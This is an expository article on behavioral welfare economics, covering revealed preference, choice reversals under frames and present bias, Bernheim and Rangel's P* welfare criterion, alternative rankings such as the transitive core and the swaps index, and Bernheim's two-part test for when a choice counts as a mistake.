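# Behavioral welfare economics: judging what is good for people whose choices conflict

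## Revealed preference and the problem of conflicting choices

Behavioral welfare economics is the study of how to judge whether people are better or worse off when their choices are inconsistent. It draws on two older fields, welfare economics and behavioral economics. Welfare economists evaluate taxes, pensions and regulations by their effects on people, and they usually measure those effects by what people choose. Behavioral economists, who borrow from psychology, have documented many cases in which a person chooses differently from the same options because they are presented differently or at another time. These conflicts make it hard to use choices to measure welfare.

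Governments already act as if people's choices were an unreliable guide to what is good for them. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) note in *Behavioral Public Economics* that policy makers defend taxes on cigarettes and sugary drinks as a way to curb harmful behavior, and that arguments for compulsory retirement saving often rest on the claim that people are shortsighted. Economists cannot make sense of these policies if they treat every purchase as proof of a benefit to the buyer, but without that assumption they need another way to tell whether the policies help.

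### From "is she better off?" to "would she choose it?"

Standard welfare economists judge whether something makes a person better off by whether that person would choose it. In a 2016 article, the economist B. Douglas Bernheim illustrates this with a policy that will lead a woman named Norma to eat a salad rather than a sandwich. Standard welfare economists would say the policy makes her better off if she would choose the salad over the sandwich. Her choice is a matter of fact that an economist can investigate by watching her or running an experiment, whereas whether she is better off looks like a matter of opinion.

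Three premises justify the swap, in Bernheim's statement of them:

1. Each person is the best judge of her own well-being.
2. Coherent, stable preferences govern her judgments.
3. Her preferences guide her choices: when she chooses, she seeks to benefit herself.

The argument needs all three premises. If Norma were a poor judge of her own good, her choice of the salad would show only what she thinks is good for her. If her preferences shifted from hour to hour, what she would choose would depend on when she was asked. And if something other than her preferences drove her choices, choosing the salad would not be evidence that she wants it. Bernheim gives two reasons for the first premise. One is the liberal idea that her view of her life should prevail because it is her life. The other is that experience is private, so Norma knows how she feels and everyone else has to guess.

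The premises also commit economists to a view of what well-being is. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe the three views that philosophers usually distinguish. Hedonists think well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain. Preference theorists think it consists in the world being the way the person wants it to be. Objective theorists think some things, such as nourishment, are good for people whether or not they want them. Modern economists are mostly preference theorists.

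Suppose a taxpayer, Norman, thinks government spending is wasteful. He pays an extra $100 in tax, which goes to families who lost their homes in a flood. He never hears of the flood, but he would gladly have given the money if he had. A hedonist has to conclude that the tax hurt him, since he experiences only a bigger bill, while a simple preference theorist has to conclude that it helped him. Bernheim and Taubinsky find neither verdict satisfactory and favor a broader preference theory, in which Norman's own preferences determine how much weight his state of mind gets relative to the facts. They admit that this version is especially hard to apply, because it is difficult to ask someone how he feels about his false beliefs without correcting them.

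Even so, the standard approach needs little data. An economist who accepts the three premises can often estimate the welfare effect of a tax from a few measurable quantities, such as how much sales fall when the tax rises.

### Revealed preference and the weak axiom

Economists have a precise test for whether a person's choices could have come from one stable set of preferences. A menu X is a set of available options. A choice function C assigns to each menu X a subset C(X), which contains the option or options the person is willing to take. For example, C({salad, sandwich}) = {salad} means that she takes the salad and turns down the sandwich.

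Revealed preference is a way of inferring rankings from this function without referring to feelings or motives. If x and y are both on a menu X and x is in C(X), then x is revealed to be at least as good as y, written x R y. If also y is not in C(X), then x is revealed to be strictly better, written x P y.

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, together with a consistency condition now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, counts four ways of reading Samuelson's wording and gives the commonest as:

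x P y implies not (y R x).

Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, a person who once takes x and passes over y never takes y from any menu where x is also available. One observed choice therefore supports a claim about every menu that contains both. Samuelson had shoppers in mind. Suppose a shopper buys basket A for $20 in a week when she could have bought basket B for $18. If she buys B the next week for $22, the axiom requires that A now cost more than $22, since otherwise she is passing over the basket she earlier revealed to be better.

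The weak axiom matters because of a theorem. Suppose a person would always choose something from any finite menu, and the analyst knows what she would choose from each. Then her choices satisfy the axiom if and only if there is a complete and transitive ranking of the options such that she always chooses whatever ranks highest on the menu. A complete ranking compares every pair of options. A ranking is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z.

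Without the condition about every finite menu, a person's choices could satisfy the weak axiom and still fit no transitive ranking. Suppose someone picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, and has never been observed choosing among all three. No pair appears on two menus, so she has not violated the weak axiom, but her choices form a cycle. Any choice from all three together would violate the axiom. If she takes only x, for example, she passes over z, which she earlier chose over x.

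Schenone (2023), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, separates two things that the axiom guarantees. The first is that her choices from pairs form a proper ranking, which rules out cycles like the one above. The second is that this ranking explains what she takes from larger menus. An example from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa shows how the second can fail. A diner offered chicken or steak tartare takes the chicken, but when frog legs are also on the menu, he takes the steak tartare.

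The diner has a sensible reason for his choices, though. Frog legs are a sign of a good kitchen, and raw beef is a better bet in a good kitchen. His choices break the axiom because the analyst wrote "steak tartare" for what were, as far as the diner could tell, two different dishes. Choices can also satisfy the axiom without being sensible. Border imagines a person who fears odd numbers so much that he ranks $2 above $1,001 and $1,001 above $1. His choices satisfy the axiom because they are perfectly consistent.

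### Frames

Many inconsistent choices have no explanation as good as the one for the frog legs. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, mention a voter influenced by the order of names on a ballot, an online shopper influenced by which product the retailer has marked as the default, and a traveler whose choice of vacation package depends on whether a casino table appears on the front page of the catalogue. They call such a feature a frame, meaning observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, independently developed nearly the same concept, which they call an "ancillary condition".

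To make room for frames, the choice function takes a second argument. C(X, f) is what the person chooses from menu X in frame f. A choice reversal is then a case in which she chooses x over y in one frame and y over x in another:

C({x, y}, f) = {x} and C({x, y}, g) = {y}.

The analyst has to decide which features of a choice belong to the frame and which to the options, because the data do not determine this. In Bernheim's example, a man ordering lunch a week ahead may choose differently at one o'clock, when he has just eaten, than at four, when he is hungry. The natural reading is that he cares about the food and that the hour of ordering is a frame. But an analyst could also suppose that he cares about both what he orders and when he orders it. A salad ordered at one and a salad ordered at four would then be different goods, and his choices would no longer be inconsistent.

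When the options are described this way, the man's choices no longer guide anybody. Suppose a colleague has to order for him. The colleague's options are "a salad ordered by a colleague" and "a sandwich ordered by a colleague", and the man has never chosen between those. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest asking whether a feature stays the same when somebody else does the choosing. A car's color stays the same, so it can be treated as part of the car, while the moment when the owner decides does not and so belongs to the frame. They present this as one sensible way to draw the line and allow that other analysts may draw it elsewhere.

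### A reversal in numbers

Time provides the standard example. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe evidence that people give more relative weight to an earlier moment over a later one as the earlier moment gets closer. Economists call this present bias. The usual way to model it is the beta-delta model, also known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson popularized in 1997. A person choosing at time t maximizes

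U(t) = u(c(t)) + β [δ u(c(t+1)) + δ² u(c(t+2)) + …],

where c(t) is what she consumes at time t and u is the utility she gets from it at that moment. The factor δ (delta) discounts the future steadily, once for each period of delay. The factor β (beta) is a single extra discount on everything that is not happening now. With β equal to 1 the extra discount disappears and the model is the ordinary one, in which the mere passage of time never changes a ranking.

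Suppose β is 0.6, δ is 1, and utility is linear, so that 10 units of consumption give a utility of 10. The person can have 10 units on Tuesday (x) or 15 on Wednesday (y), and she consumes them the day they arrive.

| When she chooses | Value of 10 on Tuesday | Value of 15 on Wednesday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 15 = 9 | 15 on Wednesday |
| Tuesday | 10 | 0.6 × 15 = 9 | 10 on Tuesday |

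On Monday both rewards lie in the future, so beta shrinks both and cancels out of the comparison. On Tuesday it shrinks only the later one. So if the Tuesday reward is between 9 and 15, she prefers on Monday to wait for the later reward, but on Tuesday she prefers not to wait. Below 9 she waits whichever day she decides, and above 15 she never waits.

With the day of choosing as the frame, C({x, y}, Monday) = {y} and C({x, y}, Tuesday) = {x}. Her choices within each day are consistent, since each day she maximizes a single formula, but the two days' choices together violate the weak axiom. Tuesday's choice gives x P y, which requires that she never choose y when x is available, but on Monday she chooses y even though x is available.

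Indifference does not explain the conflicting choices of the woman in the example. Border raises the possibility that a man who has a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday from the same cafeteria regards all three as equally good. If the woman were indifferent between x and y, a small improvement to y should lead her to choose y on both days. But if Wednesday's reward rises to 16, it is worth 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 to her on Tuesday, and she still takes the 10. On Monday she still prefers to wait, so she has a definite preference on each day, and the two conflict.

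The model gets both choices right, and it would also predict what she does with 16, or with 8, or with a delay of a week. It does not determine whether she is better off with the 10 or the 15. Her Monday formula favors the 15 and her Tuesday formula favors the 10, and the equation does not show which day's formula reflects her interests. Economists disagree about that. The name "present bias" adds a judgment about beta by suggesting that Tuesday's choice is the faulty one. Two analysts can fit the same equation to the same data and make identical predictions even if one regards beta as a distortion and the other regards it as part of what the chooser cares about.

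Her reversal shows that the second or third premise is false, but not which one. She may want different things on different days, in which case she has no stable preference to satisfy. Or she may want the same thing throughout, and one of her two choices fails to express it.

### The possible responses

One response to conflicting choices is to discard some as mistakes and judge a person's welfare by the rest. Bernheim and Rangel would keep conflicting choices unless there is a good reason to exclude them, and accept an incomplete ranking, in which x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available (a relation they write P*). Other economists model the decision process itself, with preferences and biases as separate parts, and use the model to infer preferences from choices. Economists can also look for evidence beyond choice, such as how satisfied people say they are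 or whether they understood their options. The most drastic response is to give up preference satisfaction as the standard and ask, for instance, whether people are well nourished, regardless of what they would have chosen to eat.

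## Ranking options only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel's *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents its framework as a natural extension of standard welfare economics. When a person's choices are consistent, the framework gives the same ranking as revealed preference. When they conflict, it leaves some pairs of options unranked. Neither case requires a theory of what the person really wants. Bernheim and Rangel hold that economists can defer to choices simply because they are choices, and that preferences and utility functions are tools for summarizing and predicting behavior.

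### The domain and the two relations

The basic unit is a generalized choice situation, (X, f), which pairs a menu X with a frame f. A theory of behavior specifies the person's choice, C(X, f), in each situation within some range. From that range, the analyst selects the welfare-relevant domain, the situations she will use to judge the person's welfare. She can keep them all or exclude some if she has grounds to, for instance because the chooser misread the menu.

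Bernheim and Rangel assume that every finite menu appears in the domain with at least one frame, and that the person always chooses something.

They then define two relations:

- x R' y if, in every situation in the domain where both are available, she is willing to take y only if she is also willing to take x.
- x P* y if, in every situation in the domain where both are available, she is unwilling to take y.

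R' is the counterpart of "at least as good as" and P* of "better than". The strict part of R' can differ from P* only when she is willing to take more than one thing from a menu. If x P* y, she never takes y when x is available, but she may take some third option instead of x.

If the domain includes both Monday's and Tuesday's choices, P* does not rank 10 on Tuesday against 15 on Wednesday for the woman in the present-bias example. But 17 on Wednesday is worth 0.6 × 17 = 10.2 to her on Tuesday, so she waits for it whichever day she decides, and P* ranks it above 10 on Tuesday. Wednesday amounts from 10 to about 16.7 are unranked against 10 on Tuesday.

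### Handing the decision to someone else

These definitions depend on how the analyst separates options from frames. Under Bernheim and Rangel's test, a feature belongs to the option only if it would stay the same when a planner chose for the person.

For the man who orders lunch a week ahead, how hungry he will be when he eats passes this test, but when he places the order does not. Bernheim and Rangel would include his hunger in the option by specifying what he eats at each level of hunger.

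Someone might try to keep the hour as part of the option by describing it as "a salad chosen at one o'clock" without saying who chooses. If the man picks a salad at one and a sandwich at four, a colleague ordering for him would then have to do the same, and the man's lunch would depend on when the colleague ordered. Bernheim and Rangel point out that no existing work on time inconsistency uses this standard.

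The test works less well for people who care about the act of choosing. Bernheim imagines a dieter, Norman, who is irritated when he has to turn down fattening dishes. For him, salad from a menu that includes pizza is a different lunch from salad with nothing to turn down. Suppose his town has one restaurant, which changes its menu daily, so he chooses from each menu but never between menus. If a planner brings him a dish without offering a menu, he has nothing to turn down, and none of his choices at the restaurant compares two lunches of that kind.

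Guilt raises a harder problem. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, considers a person who splits a prize equally with a partner only to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if somebody else imposed an unequal split and left him blameless. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, call this the Non-Comparability Problem, in which only the chooser's options, not the planner's, include the feelings that come with choosing.

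Asking the person whether he wants to hand the decision to someone who is certain to be selfish on his behalf may not solve the problem. Handing it over would also be his doing, so he may feel just as guilty and refuse. The problem also appears in the algebra. Suppose a utility function U(X, x), which depends on the menu X as well as the chosen option x, predicts all his choices. Adding any function W(X) of the menu alone leaves the predicted choices from every menu unchanged, since W(X) is the same for every option on it, but can reverse the answer to which menu he is better off facing.

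This is a worse problem for P* than conflicting choices would be. When choices conflict, P* leaves the options unranked, so the analyst knows that the ranking is unsettled. But the guilty man splits the money equally every time, so P* ranks the equal split above keeping everything, and a planner who follows P* gives him the outcome he would least like a planner to choose.

Bernheim and colleagues ran an experiment to see how much the act of choosing matters. Their main analysis covers 2,365 people recruited online. In some rounds a participant chose between a more equal split, such as $2 each, and a less equal one, such as $4 for herself and nothing for her partner. In other rounds a computer imposed a split. After each round participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction and four other reactions. The researchers estimated the weight of each rating from the participants' own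 choices, then used these weights to put a dollar value on every outcome.

On average, participants valued a less equal split $1.03 more when the computer picked it than when they picked it themselves. For a more equal split, the difference was $0.37. Because picking a split oneself reduces its value more when the split is less equal, a planner who infers welfare directly from the choices will overestimate how much participants gain from being given an equal split.

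When participants could also see which split the computer had passed over, the difference for the more equal split fell to $0.17, which is not distinguishable from zero, while the difference for the less equal split was still $0.76. The stakes were a few dollars, and the dollar values are based on people's ratings of their own feelings, including feelings about options they had not taken. Participants might have adjusted their ratings to justify what they had just done, but a separate group that rated its feelings before choosing gave much the same ratings.

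The usual practice is to assume that people care about the conditions of choosing only to the extent that those conditions affect what they choose. Bernheim defends this as the least problematic route to a usable framework. The assumption seems reasonable for lunch orders and most shopping, but much less so for charity or any decision that people would pay to avoid.

### Why P* never runs in a circle

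A ranking that put a above b, b above c and c above a would be useless for policy, because a planner following it could approve one improvement after another and end up where he started. P* cannot do this. The proof is short:

1. Suppose it did, so that a P* b, b P* c and c P* a.
2. Put all three on one menu. By assumption, that menu occurs somewhere in the domain.
3. She does not take b from it, because a is available. She does not take c, because b is available. She does not take a, because c is available.
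4. So she takes nothing, which contradicts the assumption that she always chooses something.

The same steps work for a circle of any length, even if only one link is P* and the rest are the weaker R'. Suppose a P* b, b R' c and c R' a. From the menu of all three she never takes b. She takes c only if she is also willing to take b, so she never takes c, and by the same reasoning she never takes a. That leaves her nothing to choose, so the circle is impossible. A planner can therefore accept changes that are "no worse" by R' as well as changes that are "better" by P*, without leaving her worse off by P* than when he started.

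P* need not be transitive, however. Bernheim and Rangel give this example, with no frames involved:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | a |
| {b, c} | b |
| {a, c} | c |
| {a, b, c} | a |

She never chooses b when a is available, so a P* b, and she never chooses c when b is available, so b P* c. But she chooses c when only a and c are available, and a from the full menu, so P* does not rank a and c, even though it ranks a above b and b above c.

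A planner can still make a recommendation despite this, because a ranking without circles always leaves at least one maximal option on a finite menu. An option is maximal if nothing else on the menu outranks it. On the full menu, a is the only maximal option, since a outranks b and b outranks c. On {a, c}, both options are maximal.

Without the last row, the analyst knows only what the person chooses from pairs. Then c also outranks a, and P* is cyclic. Every option on the full menu is outranked by another, so the analyst has nothing to recommend. The proof fails at step 2 because the menu of all three options is no longer in the domain. To fix this, the analyst has to find out what the person would choose from the full menu, either by offering it to her or by predicting her choice from a reliable model of her behavior.

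An analyst who counts only choices between two options risks a circular ranking, because throwing out every larger menu removes the condition that rules out circles. The analyst might reasonably think the restriction helps, since people may see most clearly when they compare two things at a time.

### The most an analyst can say without overruling a choice

Bernheim and Rangel's main argument for P*, rather than another incomplete ranking, is that it defers to the person's choices. A ranking overrules a choice if the person takes y from a menu, in a situation inside the domain, and the ranking puts something else on that menu above y. P* never overrules a choice, because x P* y is false by definition if she took y while x was available in any such situation.

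Other rankings also never overrule a choice, including one that compares no options and is therefore useless. Suppose Q is any strict ranking that never overrules a choice, and Q puts x above y. Then she never chooses y when x is available, because Q would overrule that choice. It follows that x P* y. P* therefore includes every comparison in Q, which is why Bernheim and Rangel call P* the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice.

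An analyst has two ways to rank more pairs than P* does. She can shrink the domain, since removing situations never removes a comparison from P* and may add some. Or she can keep the domain and overrule some of the choices in it.

No policy can improve on a choice inside the domain, in the sense of P*, by steering the person to something else that was already on the menu. Anyone who claims that a nudge helps people therefore has to argue that the choices it changes do not belong in the domain.

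Bernheim and Rangel extend the result to markets. They call an allocation efficient if no feasible alternative is unambiguously better, in the sense of P*, for everyone. If every choice counts, firms maximize profit, and the usual market failures are absent, a competitive equilibrium is efficient in this sense whatever anomalies consumers display. This is weaker support for markets than it may seem, because it follows from how little P* permits an economist to criticize. Whatever bundle a consumer picks from her budget, nothing else she could have afforded ranks above it under P*.

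A maximal option need not be one that the person would take. Bernheim and Rangel illustrate this with an example based loosely on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper. A shopper choosing jam can always take nothing. Whenever there are only two flavors and one is strawberry, he takes strawberry. Faced with thirty flavors, including strawberry, he takes nothing. Strawberry outranks every other flavor, because he never takes another flavor when strawberry is available. But strawberry and nothing are unranked, since he has taken each when he could have had the other, and both are therefore maximal on the large menu.

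One could say that taking nothing is best for him there, because that is what he chose, or that strawberry is best, because he likes it more than anything else when the display does not overwhelm him. Bernheim and Rangel think his choices alone are compatible with both readings. A ranking would have to rule out the second if it allowed an option to be maximal on a menu only when he chose it from that menu.

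### Prices, anchors and compensation

Suppose the most a person would pay for an object varies between $3 and $5, depending on the frame. At a price of $2, she buys it in every frame, so buying it ranks above not buying it. At $6, she declines in every frame, so buying it would leave her worse off. At $4, her choice depends on the frame, so the two options are unranked. Bernheim, who gives the $3 and $5 figures, concludes that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

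Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec studied behavior of this kind and named it coherent arbitrariness. Drawing someone's attention to an arbitrary number changes what she will pay, but for any given number her choices are consistent with each other. They took this as an indictment of revealed preference. Bernheim and Rangel think it is a case their framework handles well. They model it with the utility function

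U(y, z) = u(y) + d v(z),

where y and z are amounts of two goods and d is a weight that depends on the anchor, somewhere between a low value and a high one. One bundle then ranks above another if and only if it gives more utility at both the lowest and the highest weight. The object in the money example is a special case: y is money, z is one unit of the object, and d v(z) runs from $3 to $5.

If she divides a budget between the two goods, she buys the least z at the lowest weight and the most at the highest. Every bundle on the budget line between those two choices is maximal, and no other affordable bundle is. An economist who knows the range of anchors can therefore say that she buys too much or too little z only if her bundle lies outside that stretch.

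This is the ranking we would get if we imagined a separate "self" for each anchor and ranked one option above another only when all the selves agreed. P* gives the same ranking without assuming multiple selves, an idea some economists find hard to take seriously. The two methods give the same ranking whenever every menu can occur in every frame and she maximizes some utility function within each frame.

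The framework also gives dollar figures for use in policy. Compensating variation is the payment that would compensate someone for a change such as a price rise. When her choices conflict, this measure has two versions. CV-A is the payment above which she is unambiguously better off than before the change, and CV-B is the payment below which she is unambiguously worse off.

Suppose the woman in the money example has been buying the object at $2 and the government bans it. She loses $3 in the frame where she values it at $5, and $1 in the frame where she values it at $3, so CV-A is $3 and CV-B is $1. A payment over $3 compensates her in both frames and a payment under $1 in neither. A payment in between compensates her in only one, so whether it is enough is unsettled.

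For a good that people buy in varying quantities, suppose the price rises from p₀ to p₁ and she cuts her purchases from z₀ units to z₁. If the good takes up little enough of her spending that income effects are negligible, the loss at weight d is

m(d) = (p₁ − p₀) z₁ + ∫ [D(z, d) − p₀] dz, with the integral running from z₁ to z₀.

D(z, d) is the price at which she would buy exactly z units when the weight is d. The first term is the extra amount she pays for the units she still buys. The integral is how much more than their old price the units she gives up were worth to her. CV-A is m at the highest weight, and CV-B is m at the lowest. With a single weight, the two are equal and the formula is the ordinary measure of lost consumer surplus.

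If the price stays at $4 and a seller changes only the frame, from the one where she values the object at $3 to the one where she values it at $5, she buys it. She has lost $1 by her lower valuation and gained $1 by her higher one. Bernheim and Rangel show more generally that when only the frame changes, zero always lies between the two bounds or on one of them. If both frames are in the domain, P* can never show that reframing a decision made someone better off.

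### When one odd choice removes a comparison

P* requires unanimity, so a single exception removes a comparison. Suppose the woman's valuation is between $3 and $5 in each of a thousand frames. Suppose also that there is one frame in which an auctioneer raises her valuation to $40, and another in which she is distracted and would not pay $1. With both in the domain, every price from $1 to $40 is unranked. The other thousand frames don't change this, because the unranked range depends only on her lowest and highest valuations.

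With present bias, a later reward may have to be enormous to rank above an earlier one. Suppose each period is a day, β is 0.95, δ is 1 and utility is linear. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if the domain includes every conceivable way of arranging a person's decisions, a later reward ranks above tomorrow's only if it is still larger after both are reduced by 5 percent for each day of delay. A reward 30 days away must therefore be about 4.4 times as large as tomorrow's, and a reward a year away more than 100 million times as large.

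Her impatience is mild on any single day, but the number is huge because the domain includes decisions made in steps. On day 364 she would take slightly over 95 percent of the reward immediately rather than wait one more day for all of it. On day 363 she can foresee this, so she would settle for slightly over 95 percent of that 95 percent. A long enough series of such offers leads her to accept a tiny reward, although the large one was available all along. Bernheim and Rangel accept that when periods are short, their ranking may help with brief procrastination but not with retirement.

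In such cases, Bernheim and Rangel narrow the set of decisions the analyst considers. If the analyst counts only decisions that settle the whole plan at once, and the person has an ordinary budget to spread over time, the only maximal plan is the one her formula favors on the first day. Bernheim and Rangel also concede that if one theory had to cover every conceivable situation, conflicts might be common enough to make choice nearly useless as a guide. They would exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, but each exclusion needs its own justification.

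Asking the woman with the Tuesday reward which of her own choices she wants to live by cannot settle whether choices made at a distance from the reward deserve more trust. The question has to come before Tuesday's choice, so she answers it at a distance too, just as she does on Monday. Her answer also adds another situation to the domain, and a larger domain can only remove comparisons from P*.

Bernheim and Rangel show more generally that small anomalies have little effect on the welfare analysis. As choices approach those of someone who maximizes a single continuous utility function, the options that P* places above and below any given option converge to the ones that the utility function places there, and CV-A and CV-B converge to the standard compensating variation. In the money example, if frames moved her valuation only between $3.95 and $4.05, P* would leave a ten-cent band of prices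 unranked, and the standard analysis would be almost exactly right. An economist can therefore adopt P* before anyone knows how serious the anomalies are, because if they turn out to be small, the results will be close to those of the standard analysis.

This is a good answer to the worry that P* abandons standard economics because of minor anomalies, but it does not address the worry about the auctioneer. "Close" here means that in every situation, whatever the frame, each option she is willing to take lies near the one that maximizes the utility function. The theorem therefore covers small anomalies, however common, but even one large anomaly in a thousand choices violates its condition.

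### Repairing cycles and counting choices

Other economists accept that a ranking will overrule some choices and try to overrule as few as possible, or only the least trustworthy. Hiroki Nishimura's transitive core starts from comparisons between pairs, which may form cycles, and keeps only those that are consistent with the rest. It ranks x at least as high as y if, for every third option z, x is at least as good as z whenever y is, and z is at least as good as y whenever it is at least as good as x. The resulting ranking is always transitive but may be incomplete.

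The test leaves all three options in Bernheim and Rangel's example unranked. The person chooses a over b, but b beats c while a does not, so the comparison of a with b fails. The other two comparisons fail in the same way. P* does better here because it also uses her choice from the full menu.

The transitive core can also rank options that P* leaves unranked. Suppose someone wants the cheapest of three otherwise identical phone plans, at $20.00, $20.40 and $20.80, but does not notice differences under 50 cents. She is indifferent between the first and second, and between the second and third, but she picks the first over the third. The transitive core ranks the $20.00 plan strictly above the $20.40 plan, because the $20.00 plan beats the $20.80 plan and the $20.40 plan only ties with it. P* cannot rank the $20.00 plan above the $20.40 plan, because she would take either when offered only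 those two. The transitive core's inference is persuasive if her indifference comes from failing to notice the difference, but less so if she really doesn't care about 40 cents.

Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester's swaps index takes into account how often a person makes each choice. Any complete ranking of the options can be scored by the average number of menu options it places above the one she chose, weighted by how often each choice occurs. The number for each choice is how many swaps it would take to move the chosen option to the top of that menu. The swaps index is the lowest score that any ranking achieves, and the ranking that achieves it serves as the measure of her welfare.

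In the four-menu example, suppose each menu comes up once. The ranking a, b, c needs one swap, because only her choice of c from {a, c} goes against it, and every other ranking needs at least two. So a comes first. Now suppose {a, c} comes up three times and each of the other menus still comes up once. The ranking a, b, c then needs three swaps, while c, a, b needs only two, one for her choice of b over c from their pair and one for her choice of a over c from the full menu. So c now comes first, even though she chooses the same option from each menu as before.

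| Method | What it uses | Result in the four-menu example | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| P* | Every choice in the domain | a above b, b above c; a and c unranked | Every choice in the domain deserves deference |
| Transitive core | Choices from pairs | All three unranked | A comparison is trustworthy if it fits with all the others |
| Swaps index | Choices and how often they occur | a, b, c if the menus are equally common; c, a, b if {a, c} is three times as common | One ranking lies behind her choices, and frequent choices are better evidence of it |

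The swaps index can easily accommodate the auctioneer example, since one choice in a thousand barely changes the average. But Bernheim and Rangel raise two objections to any rule that follows the majority of someone's choices. One is that there is no single way to measure how often someone makes a choice. An analyst can always split one frame into many by varying some trivial detail, so she cannot simply count frames. If she counts points in time, the present-biased woman's choices are mostly patient, because the woman compares two future dates patiently on every day before the first of them and impatiently only when it arrives. If the analyst instead counts the decisions people commonly face, the woman's choices might be mostly impatient, because most of those decisions concern what to do now.

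Their other objection is that the rare choice may be the good one. Someone may understand her options only when they are presented in one particular way, and she may hardly ever see them that way. Going by her most frequent choices would then override the only ones she made with a proper understanding of her options.

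## When a choice counts as a mistake

An analyst who wants to give more weight to the choices a person made with a proper understanding must identify those choices. Most economists who write about mistakes define a mistaken choice as one that goes against the person's true preferences. Bernheim points out that this definition can be circular, because the same economists infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistaken.

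Even a better model of behavior would not settle which choices are mistakes, because any such model has several normative interpretations, as Bernheim and Taubinsky note of the beta-delta model and of behavioral models in general. An economist who labels one part of the equation "preference" and another "bias" has assumed the answer.

### Boxes and fruit

Bernheim avoids the circle by separating direct judgments, which concern outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, which concern things that lead to those outcomes. In his example, Norma can take one of two boxes, both of them shut. The red box holds apples and the yellow box holds pears. She looked inside both some time ago, but she now misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She likes bananas better than apples and apples better than pears, so she takes the yellow box.

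Her judgment about the boxes is indirect, and it is poor only because it leads her to a box with a fruit she ranks lower. There is nothing wrong with her ranking of the fruit, which is a direct judgment if fruit is what she ultimately cares about. If she ultimately wants enjoyment, that ranking is indirect too, but she knows from eating all three fruits what they are like, so her choices between open boxes are still a good guide.

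Bernheim holds that economists have found evidence only against indirect judgments. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) considers the claim that people drink too much soda because they put "too little weight" on their health. An analyst could try to prove this by showing that people who care about their health don't think about it when they buy soda, underestimate the risks, or don't grasp what an illness would do to their lives. Any of these would show that they misunderstand the consequences. But if people understand all the consequences and still think the soda is worth it, the analyst merely disagrees with them about what makes a good life.

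A critic could reply that nearly all real choices are indirect, and that if people reason badly enough about everything, there are no choices left to defer to. Bernheim agrees that some form of paternalism would then be unavoidable. But he thinks the research points to problems in limited areas, and few behavioral economists believe that people choose badly everywhere.

### The two-part test

On Bernheim's definition, a choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

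1. The person's understanding of the options or their consequences conflicts with the information she has. Bernheim calls this characterization failure.
2. The menu contains another option that she would choose over the one she took, in a situation where she does not suffer from characterization failure.

Neither condition mentions true preferences, so the definition is not circular.

Norma meets the first condition because she saw the pears and forgot them, but that alone does not make her choice a mistake. If she liked pears better than apples, she would have picked the right box for the wrong reason. But if she looks inside both boxes again and takes the red one, her earlier choice was a mistake, and a planner choosing for her should pick the red box. The planner does not need to know that she was expecting bananas, because it is enough that she forgot the pears and would have chosen differently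 had she remembered them. If she had guessed without ever looking inside the boxes, her choice would have been unlucky but not a mistake.

Bernheim and Taubinsky restate the test as a choice reversal in which characterization failure affects only one of the two choices. If it affects both, neither choice is a reliable guide. If it affects neither, both stay in the welfare-relevant domain and P* leaves the options unranked. Requiring a reversal also rules out claims that no evidence could refute. Suppose a man never orders salad, and an economist theorizes that he prefers salad but habit keeps him from ordering it. If the man would not order salad under any circumstances, Bernheim sees no basis for saying that salad would make the man better off.

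Bernheim and Rangel's best-known example is the American visitor to London who looks left, sees no cars, and steps into the street, although he knows that British traffic comes from the right. Everyone would call this a mistake, but it is harder to say why without assuming that we know what he wants. The two conditions give a reason. He looked only to the left, people cross streets largely by habit, and he says afterwards that he thought it was safe, which suggests that he misunderstood his situation. When he does look both ways, he waits for the traffic to pass. A bystander who pulls him out of the way of a bus is therefore following the choice he makes when he looks both ways.

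The test does not cover everything that can go wrong. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a chooser as someone who picks an action x from a menu X to maximize

u(g(x)),

where g gives the outcome of each action and u is how she judges outcomes. She may misunderstand what is on the menu, misunderstand g, fail to find the maximum, or have the wrong u. The first two are characterization failures. Bernheim and Taubinsky refuse to count the fourth as a mistake, because that would override her direct judgments. The third, which they call optimization failure, could be a real error, but it is hard to detect without knowing u. For example, someone might know exactly what every jam in a shop tastes like and compare only five of them to save effort.

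### Testing what people understand

The most direct evidence of characterization failure is a wrong answer to a factual question. Before Norma picks a box, researchers can ask her what is in it. For financial decisions, they can test whether people understand a principle such as compound interest. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022) used this idea in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* to find out whether financial education helps people choose better.

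Bernheim explains the method with two assets. Asset A is a $10 investment that earns 6 percent a day, compounded daily for 15 days. Asset B pays $24 in 15 days. Since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 23.97, the two pay the same amount apart from rounding. Somebody who ignores compounding would expect Asset A to pay only $19, which is the original $10 plus 15 daily payments of 60 cents.

Suppose Norman would pay up to $20 for B but only $16 for A. At a price of $18, he buys B and turns down A, which is a choice reversal. The reversal alone does not show that either choice is wrong, because the two descriptions might draw his attention to different things. But if he also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has grounds to exclude his choices about A. His choices about B can stay, because understanding the $24 figure does not require knowledge of interest.

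The gap between the two prices also measures the harm. At $18, Norman passes up an asset that is worth $20 to him, so he loses $2. The most he can lose is just under $4, at a price slightly above $16. If the price is equally likely to fall anywhere in some range, his expected loss is proportional to (20 − 16)², so halving the gap would cut the expected loss to a quarter. This is because with a narrower gap he makes the mistake at fewer prices and loses less on average when he makes it.

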